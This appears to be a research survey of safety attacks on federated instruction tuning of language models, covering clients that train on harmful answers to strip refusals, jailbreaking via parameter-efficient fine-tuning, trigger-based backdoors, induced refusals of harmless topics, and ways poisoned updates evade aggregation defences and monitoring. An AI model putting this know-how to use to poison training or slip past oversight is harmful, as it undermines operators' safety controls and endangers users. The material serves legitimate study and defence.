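# Safety attacks on federated instruction tuning of language models, and the defences against them

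## How federated instruction tuning works and where safety enters

Federated instruction tuning trains one language model on the data of many parties without those parties sharing their data. It combines two older techniques, instruction tuning and federated learning. Instruction tuning takes a model that has only learned to continue text and trains it on pairs of instructions and responses, so that it answers requests. In federated learning, each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends back only the changes to the model, which a coordinator (the server) combines. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are good training data but often too private to collect.

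Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Large Language Models*, point out that separate institutions hold much high-quality text that they cannot release for privacy or regulatory reasons, and that federated training would let them use it jointly. However, this arrangement also removes a check on the training data. When one company trains a model on data it has collected, its staff can read that data. In a federation, the server receives only model updates, and a client that trained on harmful answers sends the same kind of update as every other client.

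Written out, instruction tuning looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the given responses probable:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i; \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction and $y_i$ is its response. The formula has no term for whether $y_i$ is a good answer. The same training procedure therefore makes refusal more likely if harmful instructions are paired with safe responses (aligned data), and compliance more likely if they are paired with responses that comply (unaligned data).

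### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server first picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model. Each chosen client then trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps and uploads the result. The server averages what comes back, giving clients with more data more weight, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round. McMahan and colleagues called this rule FederatedAveraging, or FedAvg:

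$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \theta_k^{t+1}, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

$S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $\theta_k^{t+1}$ is client $k$'s model after local training.

Suppose that three clients take part and that one parameter of the shared model starts the round at 1.00.

| Client | Examples | Weight | Value after local training | Change |
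|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.3 | 1.20 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The new value is 0.5 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 1.01. Clients 1 and 2 hold 80% of the data and both raised the parameter, but client 3 made a larger change in the opposite direction and almost cancelled theirs. In real training, the server repeats this calculation for every trained parameter.

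Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not generally produce a working network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit recognisers on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random values, but when they started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same model. The clients' data can still differ a great deal, since one person's messages do not resemble the population's. Updates from honest clients therefore differ from one another, which makes a malicious update harder to identify.

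Federated training varies greatly in scale. Training a phone keyboard's model might involve 10,000 participants per round, drawn from a pool of ten million. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to study safety attacks on federated instruction tuning. Their experiments in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* used ten clients with 500 examples each and sampled three clients per round for 100 rounds. They built the experiments mostly on OpenFedLLM, a research framework for federated language-model training. They cite FedML, FATE-LLM, FederatedScope-LLM and NVIDIA FLARE as evidence of industry interest.

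### What the clients upload

Jiang and colleagues say that federated training rarely updates all of a language model's parameters, mostly because clients lack the memory and computing power to train them and the bandwidth to send them every round. Federated work usually uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs when it adapts to a new task is much simpler than the model itself. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds a product of two thin matrices:

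$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. In practice, a constant also scales the product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, $A$ and $B$ together contain 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the original.

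Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the size of a saved 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, with rank 4 and only two kinds of matrix adapted in each layer. At one megabyte per second, which McMahan and colleagues treated as a typical upper limit for their clients' upload speed, uploading the full model would take about four days, compared with 35 seconds for the smaller file. Clients in a federation therefore keep the frozen model locally and upload only the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$. The server usually averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, which is not quite the same as averaging their products. With LoRA at rank 32 and a compressed base model, Ye and colleagues could run their whole federation on a single consumer graphics card.

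### How a model learns to refuse, and how it stops

After pre-training alone, a model does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, mainly through instruction tuning on aligned data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and further training favours the kind they prefer. This learned behaviour depends on the same weights that later fine-tuning changes.

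In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that ten harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety alignment in ordinary, non-federated fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions paired with compliant responses, then tested them on 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" was the share graded 5. Ten examples raised this rate from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% in Llama-2. A hundred examples raised it to 91.8% and 80.0%, respectively. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five training steps on Llama-2.

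Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught the model an obedient persona. With the persona's prompt in place, the harmfulness rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2, although the same prompt had not been enough to defeat the original models. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples, so inspecting the training data does not fully protect a model even where inspection is possible. In another experiment, mixing 100 safe examples into the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. This is probably the closer analogy to federated tuning, where other participants' data always influences the model too, although mixing examples in one training run differs from averaging separately trained models.

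Later work has confirmed the basic finding. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) lists replications on proprietary models and with LoRA, the form of training that federated clients normally use. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), models attacked in this way keep their ordinary usefulness, so a routine quality test would not reveal the damage. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that the model may retain information about a request's harmfulness even when it complies. If so, harmful fine-tuning weakens the link between this information and refusal more than it erases the information itself, and a repair could use what remains.

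*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical account of the fragility, including the smaller losses caused by harmless data. In its model, safe behaviour depends on a few directions in parameter space, and small movements along them do great damage. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts out at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the training objective bends the path towards them. Under the paper's conditions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that movement, and so at least with the fourth power of time. The result concerns early training, and the main proof assumes that the starting model already matches its developers' aims perfectly, though the paper says that weaker conditions suffice.

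Qi and colleagues attacked models that already refused harmful requests, whereas Ye and colleagues began with the pre-trained Llama2-7B, which had not gone through safety training. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' conversations while the attackers taught it the opposite. A low safety score there means that the model never properly learned to refuse, and does not show how well a federation would preserve the refusals of a finished chat model.

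### What the server can see

In plain FedAvg, the server receives each client's upload separately, along with the number of examples the client claims to have. The server can measure the size of each update and compare its direction with the others. It can also load one client's matrices into the base model and test the resulting model with questions. It cannot read the training examples, verify how many there are, or confirm that the client ran the agreed training procedure.

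Some operators deliberately limit what the server can see of individual updates, because an update can disclose private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. If an update changes only the parameters for words the user typed, anyone who inspects it can list those words. Their remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

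Each client hides its value with random masks that cancel when the server adds the results. Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 2, in arithmetic that wraps round at 100. Clients 1 and 2 secretly agree on the random number 31, which client 1 adds to its value and client 2 subtracts. Clients 1 and 3 do the same with 88, and clients 2 and 3 with 5. The server receives 23, 81 and 9. Each number is meaningless on its own, but they add up to 113, which wraps round to 13, the true total. The full protocol adds steps for clients that lose their connection halfway, and tolerates the loss of up to a third of them.

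Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, including any that are poisoned. Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to protect against a curious server and assumed that clients would follow the rules. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a later version that stays private even if an adversary controls a third of the devices. Neither guarantee covers the content of an update, so a client can mask a poisoned update and still follow the protocol. Because the server cannot see individual updates, any defence that compares them stops working. The server can still test the combined model, but if a test fails, it cannot tell which client was responsible.

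### Kinds of attack

A malicious client may attack the shared model's output quality or its safety. In an attack on quality, the client tries to make the model worse in general or to stop training from converging. The operator has a fair chance of noticing, since ordinary test scores fall. In an attack on safety, as Ye and colleagues define it, the client wants the model to behave harmfully when it receives harmful instructions and normally otherwise, so the model should still score well on ordinary tasks.

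Privacy attacks target other participants' data. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, showed that one malicious client can make the shared model memorise a secret that another client holds, such as a card number in a standard form. Without ever seeing the number, the attacker trains its copy of the model to treat similar numbers as improbable. The honest client's training makes the true number more probable, so it stands out from the others. With language models, querying the finished model recovered up to 100% of the targeted secrets.

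Attacks also differ in method. A data poisoning attacker chooses what its local model trains on and otherwise follows the normal procedure. A model poisoning attacker alters the uploaded parameters or the local training itself. In the three-client example, client 3 uploaded 0.50 and the average came out at 1.01. With model poisoning, it could have made the average 0.50 in that same round by uploading −2.05, since 0.55 + 0.36 − 0.41 = 0.50. But that is a change of −3.05, while the other clients' changes were +0.10 and +0.20, and researchers designed robust aggregation, a family of combining rules that limit the influence of outlying updates, to counter such uploads. A data poisoning update comes from ordinary training, so it need not be an outlier.

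Outside federated learning, model poisoning requires unusual access to someone else's training run, but a federated client already has that access because it trains the model on its own machine. Model poisoning can be only modestly more effective than data poisoning alone. In Al Mamun and colleagues' tests outside the federated setting, language models leaked up to 86% of the secrets when the attacker only poisoned the data, and up to 100% when the attacker could also change the training objective. Ye and colleagues' safety attack uses only data poisoning. Both methods can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger.

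### Measures of safety and helpfulness

Ye and colleagues test safety with AdvBench, a published set of harmful instructions, and score the responses in three ways. "Rule" counts a response as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase. "MD-Judge" is a language model that reads the instruction and response together and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Both yield a safety rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive a safe response. "RM" is a reward model, which predicts how favourably a person would rate the response, on an open-ended scale where higher is better and negative values are common. They measure helpfulness with "MT-1", the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of general questions on which a language model grades the answers out of ten. Studies of backdoors more often report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

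With no attacker present, Ye and colleagues' federations scored as follows. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real conversations between people and chatbots.

| Honest clients' data | Rule | MD-Judge | RM | MT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | 82.88% | 66.15% | −1.72 | 4.19 |
| WildChat | 79.04% | 43.27% | −1.63 | 4.75 |

The two safety rates differ widely, although they describe the same responses. On WildChat, at least 35% of the responses must have contained a refusal phrase and still been labelled unsafe by the classifier. Some of these may open with an apology and then comply, which phrase matching cannot detect. For others, the classifier may be too strict. The choice of judge can thus change a safety rate by more than 35 points before any attack begins. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only responses with the worst possible grade, so subtracting it from 100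 does not give a safety rate.

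## Participants who train on harmful answers

A client can make a federation's model less safe while following the training and upload procedure exactly. In the attack that Ye and colleagues introduced, the malicious client differs from the honest clients only in its data. The honest clients train on ordinary conversations, including some refusals of harmful requests, while the malicious client trains on unaligned data.

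The attacker uses data poisoning alone to try to make the model comply with harmful requests but otherwise behave normally. It needs to know only where to find unaligned data or how to generate some with a language model, not what data the other clients hold or how the server combines their updates. Any organisation in the federation could therefore carry out the attack.

Unaligned data is easy to obtain because safety research produces it as a by-product. Researchers publish collections of harmful instructions with both safe and unsafe responses, so that developers can train models towards the safe ones. In one of these, BeaverTails, human annotators have labelled each example as safe or unsafe, so an attacker can keep only the unsafe ones. An attacker who needs more data can generate it with an openly available language model. Ye and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct to build such a set,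 which they call MaliciousGen, without any human writing. Data from two other open models also reduced safety drastically, though slightly less than Mistral's did.

Earlier data poisoning in federated learning often relied on false labels. An attacker might label pictures of cats as dogs, which pushes the model in the opposite direction from honest clients' correct labels. Ye and colleagues argue that unaligned data causes much less conflict. Honest clients mostly train the model to answer questions directly and in detail, and attackers do the same with harmful questions. The two kinds of update therefore look alike, and the robust aggregation rules that Ye and colleagues tried gave little protection. This argument is limited because honest clients' refusals do conflict with the attackers' data, though refusals are only part of what honest clients teach.

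### The effect on Llama2

In the main experiments, which also appear in the later conference version by Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025), three of the ten clients were malicious. All ten held 500 examples, so an attacker had no more weight in the average than any other client. In each of the 100 rounds, the server sampled three clients, and each trained for ten steps on batches of 16 examples. On average, a client took part in 30 rounds and went through its data almost ten times. With random sampling, about 29% of rounds would have no attackers and fewer than 1% would have only attackers.

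| Honest data | Attack data | Rule | MD-Judge | MT-1 | Fall in MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | None | 82.88% | 66.15% | 4.19 | – |
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 49.81% | 25.96% | 4.14 | 40 points (61%) |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 43.27% | 11.35% | 4.19 | 55 points (83%) |
| WildChat | None | 79.04% | 43.27% | 4.75 | – |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 38.65% | 12.31% | 4.54 | 31 points (72%) |
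| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 30.58% | 5.78% | 4.40 | 37 points (87%) |

When honest participants trained on LMSYS-Chat, the MD-Judge safety rate fell from 66.15% to 25.96% if the attackers used BeaverTails, and to 11.35% if they used generated data. With both honest datasets, the generated data reduced safety more than BeaverTails did.

The helpfulness score hardly changed on LMSYS-Chat. On WildChat it fell from 4.75 to 4.54 and 4.40. Ye and colleagues also trained WildChat federations without attackers under six other combining rules, and these scored between 4.36 and 4.70, so a score of 4.40 would give an operator little reason to suspect an attack.

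The attack also worked in an experiment where the federation had a more specialised purpose and half of each honest client's data consisted of programming exercises. The MD-Judge rate fell from 42.12% to 7.50%, while the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell only from 17.07% to 14.63%. Mistral-7B, which Ye and colleagues added as a second base model in the conference version, fared no better than Llama2. Its Rule safety rate fell from 89.81% to 45.77%, and its MT-1 score from 5.26 to 5.15.

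Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack can "reduce safety rate by 70%". This must be a relative figure, because the highest MD-Judge rate before the attack was 66.15%, and the largest fall in the Rule rate was 48 percentage points. The closest match is WildChat with BeaverTails, where the MD-Judge rate fell by 31 points, or 72% of its original value. The abstract gives the gains from defences as absolute improvements, so they cannot be compared directly with the 70%. The main text puts the MD-Judge loss for LMSYS-Chat with generated data at 52.50 points, but the table implies 54.80.

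### Why a minority has so much influence

If three of ten clients are attackers, they have 30% of the weight in the average. They can have far more influence than that on how the model treats harmful requests, because all of their training examples involve such requests, while most of an honest client's examples are unrelated.

In the federated experiments in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), each client held 500 examples, of which 15 (3%) were safety training data. Without an attacker, this was enough for a safety score of 95 from MD-Judge. If seven such clients trained alongside three attackers with 500 unaligned examples each, the federation would contain 105 examples of refusing a harmful request and 1,500 of complying with one. The attackers, though a minority of the participants, would supply 93% of the examples that bear on safety.

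This calculation is only illustrative, because the amount of aligned data in LMSYS-Chat and WildChat may be higher or lower than assumed, and examples do not all affect a model equally. But it suggests that an honest majority protects a federation only if the majority's data includes enough safe responses to harmful requests. Adding honest clients whose data covers only contract law, for example, would reduce the attackers' weight in the average but add no refusals.

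Ye and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 and 100 clients, keeping the malicious share at 30%, and it did not weaken as the federation grew. The MD-Judge rate fell from 55.96% to 11.35% with 50 clients, and from 54.62% to 9.42% with 100. The MT-1 score fell by 0.34 and 0.30, somewhat more than in the smaller federation. These runs had 15 and 30 attackers, so they do not show that three attackers could do the same to a federation of 100.

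### How the damage grows with the attackers' share

Even one attacker among ten clients has a clear effect. Ye and colleagues measured the following Rule safety rates with WildChat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the attack data.

| Malicious share | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 79.04% | 54.81% | 36.15% | 38.65% | 34.04% |

Most of the loss occurs by the time the share reaches 20%. The slight rise at 30% is probably chance, since there is no reason for a third attacker to make the model safer. It gives a rough idea of how much single runs can vary. These figures probably understate the harm, because MD-Judge classified only 12.31% of the responses as safe at a 30% share.

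Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on newer models in *Safe-FedLLM*, a January preprint that mainly proposes a detector for malicious updates. They reused Ye and colleagues' datasets and federation of ten clients, again with three sampled per round for 100 rounds, but with a smaller LoRA rank of 8. The next table gives their results for LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails without a defence. Its second column, calculated from the sampling rule, gives the expected share of rounds in which no attacker takes part.

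| Malicious share | Rounds without an attacker | Llama3.1-8B, MD-Judge | Llama3.1-8B, MT-1 | Qwen2.5-7B, MD-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 75.77% | 2.72 | 96.15% |
| 20% | 47% | 20.77% | 3.18 | 66.92% |
| 30% | 29% | 14.81% | 3.18 | 44.23% |
| 40% | 17% | 7.31% | 3.28 | 39.81% |
| 50% | 8% | 7.69% | 3.34 | 24.42% |

Two attackers among ten clients reduced Llama3.1-8B's safety rate from 75.77% to 20.77%. Only honest clients would have trained the model in nearly half of those rounds, and their updates did not undo the damage from the other rounds. With five attackers, the rate was 7.69%, almost the same as with four, presumably because there was little safety left to lose. Llama3.1-8B was no more robust than the older Llama2-7B. With three attackers, it lost 80% of its original safety rate, compared with 61% for Llama2-7B on the same pair of datasets. Differences in LoRA rank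 and other settings make this comparison inexact.

The attack did not lower Llama3.1-8B's helpfulness on these datasets. Its MT-1 score rose from 2.72 to 3.34 as the share of attackers increased, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation that attackers also train the model to answer in detail. But with WildChat, the score fell from 4.17 without attackers to between 3.78 and 4.01 with them. Tao and colleagues used a different grader, GPT-5-mini, so their scores are not comparable with those for Llama2.

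Qwen2.5-7B lost its safety more slowly than Llama3.1-8B. Tao and colleagues found that two attackers left it with a safety rate of 66.92%, more than three times Llama3.1-8B's. It also scored 20 points higher without an attack, although both models had trained on the same honest conversations. The most likely explanation for both results is that Qwen2.5-7B was already more inclined to refuse or answer cautiously before federated training began. Its safety rate still fell to 13.65% when five attackers used generated attack data.

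### Attacking a model that already refuses

An operator will often want to start from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) tested an attack on such models in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. The attack's name is usually shortened to PaaA. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) covers methods such as LoRA that train only a small part of a model. As in Ye and colleagues' attack, the malicious clients follow the protocol and choose only their training data, which here comes from the unsafe part of BeaverTails.

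Li and colleagues used four chat models: LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The honest clients adapted them to a specialised task, either medical examination questions (MedQA) or mathematics problems (MetaMathQA). Up to five of the 15 clients were malicious. All 15 took part in every round, so the attackers never missed one, unlike those in the experiments with sampling. Each client trained for 50 steps per round, five times as many as in Ye and colleagues' federation, and at a learning rate 20 times as high.

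Besides LoRA, Li and colleagues tested two methods that train fewer parameters. (IA)³ leaves all the weights frozen and learns factors that strengthen or weaken certain signals inside the model. LayerNorm tuning trains only the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, which keep the model's signals at a consistent size. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, LoRA trained 40 million parameters, (IA)³ 0.6 million and LayerNorm tuning 0.3 million, out of almost seven billion.

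The attack success rate was the share of responses to harmful instructions that an OpenAI model judged harmful. Li and colleagues caution that this judge is only approximate. Before training, the success rate was below 4% for all four models. With malicious clients present, it exceeded 70% by round 20 in most of the LoRA runs, and typically reached 40% to 60% with the other two methods. An attacker can therefore undo much of a model's safety training through about 0.004% of its parameters. This is consistent with the view that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the model, since a very restricted change can still affect them.

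Attacks succeeded less often against (IA)³ and LayerNorm tuning, but that does not make these methods good defences. A method that can change the model less learns less from honest clients as well as from attackers. When no attacker was present, LoRA was the only method that improved medical accuracy in all four models, and the others sometimes reduced it.

Li and colleagues give the most detailed figures for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, which they trained with LoRA and ordinary averaging for 20 rounds. Three of the 15 clients were malicious. JailbreakBench is a second published set of harmful instructions.

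| Honest clients' data | Medical accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.9% | 80.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Medical | 64.5% | 71.1% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.2% | 83.5% | 49.5% | 36.1% |
| Half the clients medical, half mathematics | 59.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

A hospital group that ran the medical federation would have seen the accuracy gain it wanted, from 56.9% to 64.5%. It would not have noticed that the attack success rate had also risen, from 1.3% to 83.5%, unless it had tested the model with harmful instructions.

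The attack was much less successful when the honest clients trained on mathematics. This training may have made the model worse at writing answers that the judge would recognise as harmful, since it also reduced medical accuracy from 56.9% to 26.2%. The lower success rate therefore need not mean that mathematics data protects the model's refusals. Still, the honest clients' data can change the success rate by more than 30 points while the number of attackers stays the same.

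### Preventing safety and removing it

Experiments on pre-trained models and those on chat models measure different kinds of safety loss. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, reports refusal rates near 0% before any attack for the pre-trained models it tested. The attackers in Ye and colleagues' experiments, which used pre-trained models, therefore prevented safety from being learned, and the loss is the difference in safety between a model trained with attackers and one trained without them. Li and colleagues started with chat models, so the loss in their experiments is the drop in safety from before federated training to after it.

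The attackers may not have caused all of this second gap, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Li and colleagues therefore also ran federations with no malicious clients, and the success rate rose most when malicious clients took part. In both kinds of experiment, comparing federations with and without attackers is the right way to measure the effect of the attack alone. To judge whether the finished model is safe to release, an operator needs its actual safety rate, whatever caused it.

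The distinction between pre-trained and chat models only partly separates the two kinds of loss. Qwen2.5-7B's high score without an attack may come partly from what it had learned before the federation. If so, the attackers both removed some safety and prevented the model from learning more. Ye and colleagues' and Tao and colleagues' tables give no safety rate for the models before federated training, so we cannot separate the two effects in their results.

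*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* notes that work on federated alignment typically assumes that clients provide safety training, because fine-tuning weakens a model's existing safety however well its developer trained it. Under this assumption, honest clients counteract the attackers whenever the server selects them. In Li and colleagues' federations, by contrast, honest clients trained only on medicine or mathematics. The model's only protection was its existing safety, and the honest data contained no examples of refusal to renew it.

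In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, three malicious clients trained alongside nine honest ones on medical questions for the first five rounds and then left. By then, the attack success rate had reached up to 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench. The honest clients continued for about six more rounds, and the rates did not change significantly. Expelling an attacker therefore does not by itself restore the model's safety. Honest clients with aligned data might have repaired some of the damage, but the experiment did not include any.

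An operator who starts from a chat model can give the same harmful instructions to the original model and the federated one. A large difference between their responses is a clear sign that something went wrong in training. The operator can also return to the original if the attack makes the federated model unusable or if they discover it in time. A federation that starts from a pre-trained model has no earlier safe version, and a low safety rate at the end could equally mean that the honest clients had too little aligned data. Ye and colleagues' WildChat federation, for example, had a low MD-Judge rate even without an attacker.

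## Backdoors and induced refusals

If an attack removes all of a model's refusals, an operator can detect the damage by sending the model a few harmful requests. Other attacks change the model's behaviour only in circumstances the attacker chooses. A backdoor takes effect when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string of letters, an ordinary word or a style of writing. An induced refusal makes the model decline harmless questions about one topic, or from one group of people, and answer everything else as before.

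Backdoors and induced refusals overlap, since a trigger can set off a refusal and a topic can act as a trigger. In practice, they differ mostly in who supplies the trigger. Someone usually has to put an artificial trigger into the input to activate a backdoor, whereas users set off an induced refusal by asking ordinary questions.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, write the attacker's training objective as the sum of two losses:

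$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\right]$$

Here $x_c$ is an ordinary instruction with its proper response $y_c$, $x_b$ is an instruction that contains the trigger, $y_b$ is the response the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A client that trains only on unaligned data doesn't need the first term, but a backdoor does, because the model has to learn to respond differently when the trigger is present.

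Researchers therefore measure attack success twice, with the trigger and without it. The following figures from *BackdoorLLM* are the share of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over five kinds of trigger. They come from non-federated fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Original, no trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.1% | 34.0% | 84.2% |
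| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.5% | 10.3% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.1% | 36.0% | 84.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.5% | 57.6% | 88.9% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored Llama-2-13B-Chat was as safe as the original, and Mistral-7B-Instruct even looked safer than before the attack. The smaller Llama-2 model lost some safety even without the trigger, so the harm is not always limited to prompts that contain it.

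A backdoor can also fail to depend on its trigger. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with FedAvg and up to 40% malicious clients. On average, triggers made the model refuse 61% of harmless requests, and it refused almost none without them. But when the attackers wanted harmful answers, they got them 47% of the time with a trigger and 44% without, which is effectively a general loss of refusal.

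### How a trigger survives averaging

A malicious server can also plant a backdoor, as in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), but a client's backdoor has to survive averaging with other clients' updates, which is difficult in a large federation. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues simulated a word predictor with 80,000 participants. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 400 participants to make the backdoor work half the time. Eight were enough if they enlarged their updates so that the average produced the model they wanted, as client 3 could have done in the earlier three-client example.

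Federations for instruction tuning are often much smaller, and data poisoning can be enough to attack them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three of ten clients train on examples with a trigger, and consider only the direction in parameter space that links the trigger to the attackers' response.

In the first round, each attacker moves its copy of the model one unit in this direction. The seven clean clients have no examples that contain the trigger, so their training neither consistently strengthens nor consistently weakens the link. Their copies drift slightly in both directions and the drifts largely cancel, so the average across all clients moves about 0.3 units.

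That is not enough for the trigger to work, so the attackers' loss on triggered examples is still high when the next round begins, and they push again from the new starting point. If the trigger takes effect at 3 units, they get there after about ten rounds, so averaging only slows the attack.

Clean clients could stop the link from forming only by moving in the opposite direction. If each of them moved back 0.5 units, the average would change by 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05. They would do this if their own data contained the trigger together with normal responses, which may happen when the trigger is an ordinary word but not when it is a rare string of letters.

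A backdoor tends to fade once the attackers leave. Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, explain that honest clients may change the same weights, so each further round could erase the backdoor. In a small next-word predictor, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24. When the attackers changed only weights that honest clients hardly used, the rate stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. These results come from an older and much smaller kind of network, so the numbers of rounds may not carry over to language models with LoRA.

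Natural triggers carry a risk of correction, but the attacker need not be present when the model is in use, because other people supply the trigger unknowingly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call these backdoors semantic, because they respond to the meaning or content of an unaltered input. For instance, an image classifier might mislabel all cars of a certain colour. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, found that natural features such as sunglasses still work as triggers in federated image models. They warn against judging a defence only by tests with artificial patches.

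### Poisoned examples spread over honest clients

An attacker does not need to join the federation. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies federations in which the server and every client are honest but some of the clients' data is poisoned. Clients often train on public datasets, crowdsourced work or conversations with users, and an outsider can contribute to all of these. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that poisoning such a source costs no more than $100.

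Their example of a natural trigger is a common adverb of the kind used to introduce the first point in a list. A user asked ChatGPT to add an invitation to click a malicious link whenever a question contained such a word, and it did. A company that collects user conversations might then train a model on this one. However, the transcript also contains the user's request, which weakens the example. Training on it would teach the trigger only if the training set separated the later question from that request.

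The paper's main idea is that small amounts of poison in many places add up. It splits the update of an affected client $k$ into parts:

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda')\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda'\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k$$

The first part comes from ordinary examples, the second from poisoned ones, and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The backdoor parts point in nearly the same direction for all affected clients, so averaging preserves them. If ten clients each contribute 0.1 units in that direction, the average is 0.1, the same as if one client had contributed 1.0 and the other nine nothing. A server might notice one client contributing 1.0, but no client stands out when all ten contribute 0.1.

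To track this build-up, Zhao and colleagues define a backdoor signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta_{\text{global}}) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}} - \text{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta_{\text{global}}) \rVert^2}$$

$\Delta_{\text{global}}$ is the combined update, and $\hat{v}$ is the estimated backdoor direction, calculated as the affected clients' average update minus the clean clients' average update. If the combined update moves 3 units along $\hat{v}$ and 6 units at right angles to it, the ratio is $3^2/6^2 = 0.25$. A server could not use this ratio as a detector because it would need to know in advance which clients were affected.

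In the experiments, the ratio rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then declined slowly. It declined because the model had learned the trigger, not because the backdoor was disappearing. Once the trigger is learned, the poisoned examples produce little loss and hardly change the model, so the affected clients' updates come to resemble the clean ones. A detector that compares clients late in training therefore has smaller differences to detect. The peak was highest when about half the clients were affected. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower ratios above that proportion to the shortage of clean clients for comparison.

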